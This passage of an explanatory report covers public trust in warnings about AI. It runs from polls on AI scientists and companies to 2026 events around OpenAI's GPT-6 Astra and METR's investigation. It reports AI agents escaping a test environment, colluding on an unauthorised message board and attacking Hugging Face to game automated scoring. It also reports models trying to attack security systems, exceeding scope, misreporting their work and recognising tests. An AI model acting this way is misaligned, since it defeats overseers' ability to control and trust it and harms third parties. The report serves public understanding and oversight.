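| Recommends a policy | Usually none, with a slight loss over nuclear power | One experiment with an invented scientist |
| Endorses a candidate | Large loss among opponents (−0.63 to −0.85) and little or no gain among supporters | One large experiment, with no evidence on how long it lasts |

The last figures apply only to people who preferred the other candidate. In an audience split evenly between the parties, the average loss of trust in *Nature*'s knowledge would be about 0.37. That is still more than ten times the loss a statistical agency risks by printing a range beside its estimate.

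## Whom does the public believe about AI?

The public trusts AI scientists less than other scientists, at least in the United States. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Pollsters have also asked about AI companies and the government, but mostly whether people expected them to behave well rather than whether people would believe them about a danger.

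### Competent but less trustworthy

Annenberg drew its samples from a panel chosen to represent American adults. In November 2023, 1,538 people answered questions about climate scientists. In February 2024, 1,555 people answered questions about AI scientists and scientists in general, and 1,716 did so in February 2025. Respondents rated each group of scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 items, covering whether the scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work is beneficial. A higher score is more favourable, even on items about faults such as cutting corners.

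The simple average of the 13 scores in 2025 was 2.97 for AI scientists and 3.30 for scientists in general. Climate scientists averaged 3.26 in 2023. The table shows some of the items.

| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
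| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Avoid cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low ratings of AI scientists mainly to doubts about their prudence, specifically the belief that their work has unintended consequences. Of the 13 items, AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences in both years, and they trailed climate scientists most on it. However, in 2025 they trailed scientists in general slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), so doubts about prudence are only part of the explanation. They trailed by only 0.11 on cutting corners, so people seem to worry more about where the research will lead than about whether the researchers are careless.

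Americans rated AI scientists 0.68 points lower for trustworthiness than for competence, about twice the difference for scientists in general. Choosing a more eminent AI scientist to inform the public would therefore do little to address its main doubt, which is about trustworthiness.

The public's opinion of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI tools had spread since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the distrust is more than a passing reaction to something new, but one year is a short time to test that.

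It is also unclear whom Annenberg's respondents had in mind, since an "AI scientist" could be a professor or an employee of OpenAI. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites research in which Americans struggled to name any living scientist, so some respondents may have pictured a chief executive they had seen on television. If so, the survey partly measured opinions of AI companies.

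Annenberg also did not ask whether people would believe an AI scientist's warning. Someone who thinks AI research has harmful side effects may readily believe a researcher who says so.

### Little party divide, so far

Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 17% for scientists in general, but 2% for AI scientists. Adding people's news habits raised the figure for AI scientists to only 7%. Dror Walter concluded that AI had "not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

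The gap between liberals and conservatives seems to be narrow because liberals, who usually think well of scientists, rate AI scientists lower. If the two groups were about equally far from the average, liberals rated AI scientists at about 3.1, compared with 3.7 for scientists in general. Conservatives rated AI scientists at roughly 2.8, almost the same as scientists in general. On this rough calculation, liberals account for almost all of the difference between the public's ratings of AI scientists and of scientists in general.

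Later surveys also found little disagreement between the parties about the danger itself. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. So did 48% of people with the highest regard for science as an authority and 53% of those with the lowest. But 37% of the people with the highest regard for science expected large benefits from AI, compared with 18% of those with the lowest.

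Questions closer to policy have divided people more. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. President Trump had by then opposed a slowdown, so some Republicans may have been following him. Earlier, in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans viewed AI's impact negatively. These surveys used different questions, so they do not establish that the divide is growing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which opinions did not closely follow party.

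The partisan gap in trust in the government's handling of AI has already reversed, as it did for the CDC. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. People might therefore judge a federal official's warning about AI by party loyalty, a problem an AI scientist would so far mostly avoid.

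### What pollsters asked in 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and how much they had in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government, and 59% had little or none in companies. Since August 2024, the share who doubted the government had risen by five percentage points, while the share who doubted companies had not changed.

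Most Americans nevertheless want the government involved. The October poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many of these adults must also doubt that the government can do this.

In August, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Pew did not mention any company or official. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned and 11% were more excited, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. In 2021, the figures were 31% and 25%.

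The same month, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. The question, as quoted in *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026), was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Most respondents did not trust any of the nine executives listed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him, while 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. If "trust" and "don't trust" were the only options, that 81% may include many people who had barely heard of Karp. The survey did not cover older Americans.

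In the latest of these polls, from November, Pew asked a random half of its sample, 1,754 adults, about the leaders of technology companies. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4% had a great deal of confidence that these leaders would act in the public's best interests, and 29% had a fair amount. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, describes this as lower than for the other groups in the survey, but elected officials scored practically the same, at 32%. Journalists scored 52% and the military 75%. In October 2025, 79% of adults expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in medical scientists (Pew Research Center, 2026).

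| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | What the pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 5,119 US adults | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or none |
| Pew, February | The same people | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew, August | 3,488 US adults | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 55% of under-30s were more concerned |
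| CNBC and Generation Lab, August | Over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 | Trust in nine executives to act responsibly on AI | 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% said it was too fast |
| Pew, November | 1,754 US adults | Confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% had at least a fair amount |

### Acting responsibly and telling the truth

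Someone can distrust an AI executive's conduct and still believe what he says, so these polls don't show that people would disbelieve a warning from an AI company.

Two people can both tell a pollster that they don't trust an executive to act responsibly, yet have reason to react differently when he announces that his company's new model is dangerous. If the first thinks he would hide a danger to protect his sales, she should take the announcement very seriously, because she thinks he would rarely admit a danger unless it were real. If the second thinks he exaggerates dangers to make his product sound powerful, the announcement gives her little reason to change her mind. With the invented warning rates used earlier for a manufacturer and a seller of protective equipment, the first should raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to about 51%, and the second only to about 7%.

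Conversely, a listener may think that an executive is decent and sincere, but that years among colleagues who share his fears have distorted his view. She would trust him to act responsibly but still discount his warning.

The polls are a better guide to how people might receive a reassurance. If two-thirds of adults doubt that technology leaders will act in the public's interest, many will probably also doubt a leader who says his product is safe, because he gains from saying so whether or not it is true. This is still an inference, because the pollsters did not show anybody a reassurance.

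The questions about government raise a similar problem. Regulating AI effectively requires good policy decisions and enforcement. A government scientist might measure a model's abilities accurately even if Congress passes no law about them, so someone with no confidence in regulation could still reasonably believe the measurement.

A few poll questions come closer to measuring perceived honesty. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust* reports that two-thirds of respondents in a poll, apparently the one in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The article goes too far in suggesting that people don't think the companies behind AI are telling the truth. A business can fail to disclose something without lying, and "businesses" includes a bank with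 a chatbot as well as the company that developed the model.

It would be most useful to give people a list of possible speakers and ask which ones they trust for information about AI's dangers. KFF asked a similar question about COVID-19 vaccines, but the table has no such question about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) is not about AI in particular, but it reports that in September 2026, 75% of adults had at least some trust in information from local news organisations, 62% in information from national ones and 38% in information from social media sites. A scientist's warning might therefore seem more believable in a local newspaper than on social media, but the poll did not test this.

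Some older poll questions asked whom people trusted to control AI rather than whom they believed about it. In July 2023, 82% of 1,001 American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Many people would say the same about any industry regulating itself. The poll also came from a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI.

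### Six speakers on Weibo

An experiment can test belief more directly by giving people the same warning from different speakers. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese study that did this in April 2026 with 635 adults from an online panel.

Participants looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, about a risk from AI. The source was a scientist, a government body, an AI company, a traditional news organisation, a popular science commentator or an AI system, and the risk was either "visible" or "invisible". Each person saw one of the 12 versions, chosen at random. They rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading the post.

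Meijuan Zhang's description of the data gives no results, so we can't tell from it which source people believed most. The experiment had only about 106 people for each source, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference between two sources only if that difference was at least 0.4 standard deviations. It could probably detect an effect as large as the one *Nature*'s endorsement had on Trump supporters, but it could easily miss one the size of the loss of trust from a vague caveat (0.21).

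Six sources make 15 pairs. If the source made no difference, a researcher who tested every pair at the usual 5% significance level, without correcting for the number of tests, could expect nearly one "significant" result by chance.

Every post described a risk and apparently none gave a reassurance, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI company is more persuasive when it warns people than when it reassures them. Every post also seems to have named a source, so, as in the comparison of Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, nobody could tell whether one name had raised belief or the other had lowered it.

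An AI system is an unusual source for warnings about AI, and few Americans seem ready to accept one. Eom and colleagues found that only 26% at least somewhat agreed that systems such as ChatGPT can tell what is true from what is false. An AI system's warning about AI might still gain some credibility by appearing to go against its developer's interests.

Results from China may not apply elsewhere. A survey by the accountancy firm KPMG, which Axios reported in 2023, found that 86% of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government, but even a much smaller gap could change how much people trust a government source relative to a scientist.

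A larger experiment could answer the main question fairly cheaply. Researchers could attribute the same AI finding to a developer, an independent evaluator, a government scientist, a minister or nobody, with a warning and a reassuring version for each. They would need about 390 people per version, or 3,900 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of the ten versions. That is fewer people than Zhang used to study *Nature*'s endorsement.

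Surveys taken before and after a public event, such as one at Harvard, are much weaker evidence. People who choose to attend are probably more interested in the subject than the general public, and may be more willing to change their minds. Without a similar audience that heard a different speaker, nobody can separate the speaker's effect from that of the argument, the discussion or the other people in the room. Some people may also change their answers because they guess what the organisers hope to find. Answers given that evening also do not show what people will believe a month later. In Hovland and Weiss's study, students no longer favoured the more credible sources after a month.

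### Borrowing evidence from health

Until there are more experiments on AI, researchers have to rely on evidence about vaccines and epidemics to answer many questions about whom the public believes. That evidence applies to some questions better than others.

The experiments on admitting doubt are probably the easiest to apply to AI. When a health authority turned out to be wrong, people lost less trust in it if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand, and there is no obvious reason this would happen only with vaccines. But Guo and colleagues found signs that the effect of mentioning scientific disagreement depends on the subject, so some results for vaccines might not hold for AI.

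The comparison between politicians and experts is harder to apply to AI. The experts in the lockdown experiment did not put off either side, but they included the World Health Organization, and nearly four in five Americans have confidence in medical scientists. AI scientists scored just below the middle of the scale for trustworthiness, so they may not have the same advantage over a politician. A politician might also put off fewer opponents than during the pandemic, since Democrats and Republicans seem to agree more about the risks of AI than they did about lockdowns.

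AI also has no obvious equivalent of the family doctor, whom people trusted more than the CDC about COVID-19 vaccines. A doctor knows her patients from treating them and can answer their questions. Hardly anyone has a personal adviser on AI. People may have to rely on a relative who works with computers, but he may know very little about the most advanced models.

The effect of a warning about AI is also hard to measure through people's behavior. Larsen and colleagues could check whether Trump's advertisement worked by counting vaccinations. Most warnings about advanced AI give researchers no similar action to count, because an individual can do little to protect herself from a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Researchers would have to measure her estimate of the danger or her support for a law instead. Support for a law also depends on her values, so it would be a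 poor measure of whether she believed the speaker.

The surveys give another reason not to treat policy support as a measure of belief. In the Annenberg data for 2025, political ideology and opinions of AI scientists together explained 20% of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research, compared with 61% for climate research. Among those opinions of AI scientists, the best predictor was whether people expected the research to be beneficial. The scientists' perceived credibility was about half as strong a predictor.

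Health research is least helpful on whether the public will believe companies. The experiments by Flores, Abu-Akel, Robertson and their colleagues compared politicians, doctors and celebrities, but not vaccine manufacturers. The company that develops an AI model is often the first to know what the model can do. The closest evidence on how people respond to such a speaker comes from outside health. State officials stopped relying on Met Ed after it played down the accident at Three Mile Island, and the lawyer in the mayoral experiment persuaded more people when he said what they did not expect. Neither case establishes how people will respond when a company warns that its product is dangerous but keeps selling it.

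## Who announces AI capabilities and risks today?

In August 2026 OpenAI warned the public that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It gave the model to its first customers less than four weeks later. Independent evaluators, academics, AI company employees and President Trump also made announcements about AI that year. They knew different things and had different reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

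| Speaker | What they know first-hand | What they gain or lose by speaking | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, training methods and failures | A warning may attract customers, or it may delay sales | Evaluators it lets in, and outside companies whose software or systems its models have broken into |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever tests and records the developer allows | Its reputation, and perhaps its future access | The developer, and anyone who can repeat the test |
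| Academic scientist | Their own experiments | Attention and funding, but usually no sales | Other scientists |
| Employee | Unpublished work inside the company | Their job, their shares and their colleagues' goodwill | Mostly colleagues |
| Politician | Official briefings and intelligence | Votes, and sometimes an industry's support | Legislators, journalists and courts |

### A warning and a reassurance in one post

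OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, and said it was important to be transparent with the public and with security specialists. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

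On 1 September, OpenAI went further in *Path to Astra* (2026), judging that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

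In the same post, OpenAI also assured readers that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of their requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

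In its post, OpenAI therefore reported several findings, judged that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were adequate, and announced its decision to release the model. OpenAI would also profit from selling it.

Outsiders will find the reassurance harder to check than the warning. A software company can confirm a flaw by examining its own code, but nobody can confirm that a model will behave well in situations the testers never thought of. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in December. The company said that fixed tests cover only known risks, and that more capable models can notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour. Astra's perfect record might mean that it behaved well or that it recognised the test.

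### Is the warning an advertisement?

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, claimed that its Claude Mythos model could get past sophisticated security measures. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic on a podcast of using fear to sell the model. He also suggested that the hype was a way to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group.

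OpenAI's announcements invite the same suspicion. Five days before the August warning, the company published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it told customers "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

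In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical too. Its customers are security researchers OpenAI has vetted, and they take a Critical rating as a sign that the product works.

A claim can be good marketing and still be true. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes. Its response is evidence that the flaws were real, so OpenAI's motives hardly matter in this case.

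Most of OpenAI's risk judgements are harder to confirm, so it helps to look at the company's actions as well as its statements. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's concern to that incident and to the early evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

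In late September OpenAI also held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. In the meantime OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

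Delays like these are better evidence than words, because a company that only wanted publicity would rarely choose to lose sales. In the earlier invented example, a warning from a speaker who gains from alarm raised the chance of a serious danger from 5% to only about 7%. Suppose this speaker also postpones its product after half of its warnings about real dangers, but after only 5% of its false alarms. A listener who hears the warning and sees the delay should then put the chance of a serious danger at about 44%.

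How far this applies to OpenAI depends on how much the delays hurt the company, which is hard to judge from outside. The August delay lasted only a few weeks, and customers could still use the original Astra while they waited for an update. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so ordinary commercial caution might explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. And because the company shelved it for exceeding its instructions rather than for its hacking ability, the decision is weak evidence for the Critical rating. On the other hand, OpenAI had strong reasons not to look slow. It was in a close race with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

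A marketing motive would explain the launch slogan much better than it would explain the pauses. OpenAI probably believed its own warnings, but that does not mean its tests measured the danger correctly.

Other critics thought OpenAI was not worried enough. TechRadar reported that many experts believed the company had released Astra without adequately testing its reasoning and monitoring. A longer delay might have satisfied them, but it would not have satisfied anyone who thought the danger was invented.

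### An accident with two reports

The July break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the security incident, on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it admitted this the next day. OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". A reader who saw only the title might have thought OpenAI was helping the victim of somebody else's attack.

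Two fuller reports appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Two of its staff wrote its report with one person from Redwood Research, another research group.

OpenAI's report was mostly about its own failures. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

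METR concentrated on what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it, whereas the press had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers.

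OpenAI's report told the public more about the company's mistakes than METR's independent report did, partly because the two organizations had agreed that METR would not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI used outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they advised OpenAI and did not report to the public.

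Hugging Face was a more independent check because it had its own records of the attack and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish them. Its account, published on 29 July, contained more technical evidence than OpenAI's. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. She asked the company why and got no reply.

### What METR needed from OpenAI

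METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and added one of its seven questions. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR stated at the top of the published version that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

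METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did much of the reading. METR noticed no lies by Sol but could not rule them out, and it found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers could not question the main model behind the attack, an internal prototype, because OpenAI had shut it down.

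More access improved METR's report. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out that they were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, and METR substantially revised the report. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but it could have refused, and METR would then have had to publish a weaker report or none at all.

METR disclosed in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies, and that its researchers knew they might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These incentives had influenced "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although METR stood by its conclusions. The committee that examined the 2003 smallpox programme had wanted the CDC to be this explicit about limits on what it could say. Readers of METR's report can be wary of its tone and omissions while still relying on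 its estimate that 700 agents took part.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

Governments could also give investigators a legal right of access, as they do after plane crashes. Investigators who did not need a company's invitation would have less reason to soften their reports. Companies might respond by keeping fewer records or by telling investigators only what the law required. In 2026 OpenAI was still choosing which outsiders to let in. That November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #195* that OpenAI had taken on new evaluators, whom he called "somewhat embedded".

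### Two scores for one model

Evaluators who only measure a model's abilities need less from the developer but still depend on it to some extent. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out for itself. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gave Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so Astra could reuse its earlier work. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

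The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how much the software affected Astra's score. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than under the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

Both scores are genuine. The higher one fairly represents what Astra can do with the best available support, while the lower one is better for comparing it with other models. But many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which Sol had scored using the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted making this mistake in its launch coverage. On the same harness, Astra's score was still about eight times Sol's.

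ARC Prize had published the caveat but could not make journalists repeat it. It also gave OpenAI some help with publicity. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. Kamradt had good evidence for this, but OpenAI was still relying on an evaluator's credibility, as Ford had relied on Salk's and Sabin's.

ARC Prize must have tested Astra before the launch, which required OpenAI's cooperation. ARC Prize can repeat a test like this once a model is on sale, so it risks less than METR does by offending a developer. However, it calls the reasoning preserved by the Provider Adapter "opaque", so it could not fully inspect how Astra achieved the higher score.

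### Scientists outside the companies

University scientists usually have no AI model to sell, but they may know much less than the developer about a new model. The day after OpenAI launched Astra, Fortune (2026) asked two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, about the test scores OpenAI had published. OpenAI had noted that each score was the highest Astra achieved at any level of effort. Reuel and Hardy said a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that "it's better for their marketing". They also found that OpenAI's technical document on Astra did not always properly explain how the company had run the tests.

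Their criticism was about claims of AI ability, but it also applies to warnings of danger. If OpenAI does not fully describe a test, an outside scientist can point out what is missing but cannot determine what the right score would have been.

Other scientists focus on evidence that is already public. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research by many people and does not recommend particular policies. This keeps the risk judgement separate from the policy decision, as at Three Mile Island. But the report takes months to write, so it will include little about the newest models, and it still depends on what developers choose to publish.

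Economists need less access, because they study what AI does to jobs and wages. In July more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures called for action on the disruption AI could cause. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Acemoglu is known for doubting that AI will greatly raise productivity, so his warning may seem more believable than one from an enthusiast. But the warning is consistent with his doubts, because a company can replace workers with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. Nobody can fully check the forecast until about 2036.

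### Employees ask for a way to slow down

Employees of AI companies can see unpublished results that academics cannot. More than 1,200 of them, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

Employees at frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explained that these tools would make it possible to slow AI development if that became necessary. But CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported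 that the employees wanted a slowdown. Someone who read only CNN's version might have concluded that the people building AI thought it was already dangerous, when many of them may have wanted only to be prepared.

The 1,324 signatories included senior figures such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, another AI company (Willison, 2026). OpenAI itself welcomed the idea, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

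This support makes the letter harder to interpret. An employee who criticises her company risks her job, so people have good reason to take her seriously. She risks much less by signing a letter that her chief scientist has signed and her employer supports. The 1,200 signatures are also not independent warnings, because many signatories had probably seen the same evidence and talked to the same colleagues.

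Guggenheim noted that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become extremely rich, and a slowdown might reduce the value of their shares. It could also increase that value if the rules imposing it made it harder for new companies to catch up. The employees' financial interest therefore doesn't clearly favor either alarm or silence.

A company might want all its rivals to slow down with it and still refuse to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, said after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". His company's continued work on new models does not show that he was insincere.

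Some employees have given up more to speak out. Jacob Coxon quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. By November he had also pledged to donate his shares, according to Mowshowitz. It would be hard to accuse him of talking up the company for profit. Although his sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, it isn't evidence that his warning is correct.

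### A president renames the technology

Trump responded to such appeals by letting the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page agreement in which the companies promise safety policies, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. The law firm saw it as a change of direction. In June Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release, but in September he endorsed what he called "self-policing".

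Signing the accord added little to what the public knew about the danger. The executives did not have to publish any findings, and the accord appears to have no legal force. It may also have done little for the signers' credibility, since polls had found that most Americans had little confidence that either AI companies or the government would handle the technology well.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, wherever the law allowed. The change could affect how people understand official statements about risk. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A government scientist who reports that a chatbot gives bad medical advice may now have to call the chatbot super intelligence. Some readers will overestimate what the chatbot can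 do, while others may start to discount everything the agency publishes about AI.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. The other leaders, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, are a lawyer, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and a former venture capitalist. None of them has a career in AI research. Clayton may have intelligence about foreign AI programmes that no scientist outside the government has seen, but he often could not publish it.

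The Force also has two aims that may conflict. Trump wants it to keep the United States leading the world in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. The British agriculture ministry had a similar conflict when it was responsible for both food safety and farmers' incomes. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. He may be right, but people worried about a dangerous American model will wonder whether he would treat that danger as more important than the risk of falling behind.

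The Force could still give the government better evidence. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around February 2027. It is also reviewing how companies tell the government about hacks and other incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the Force had told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

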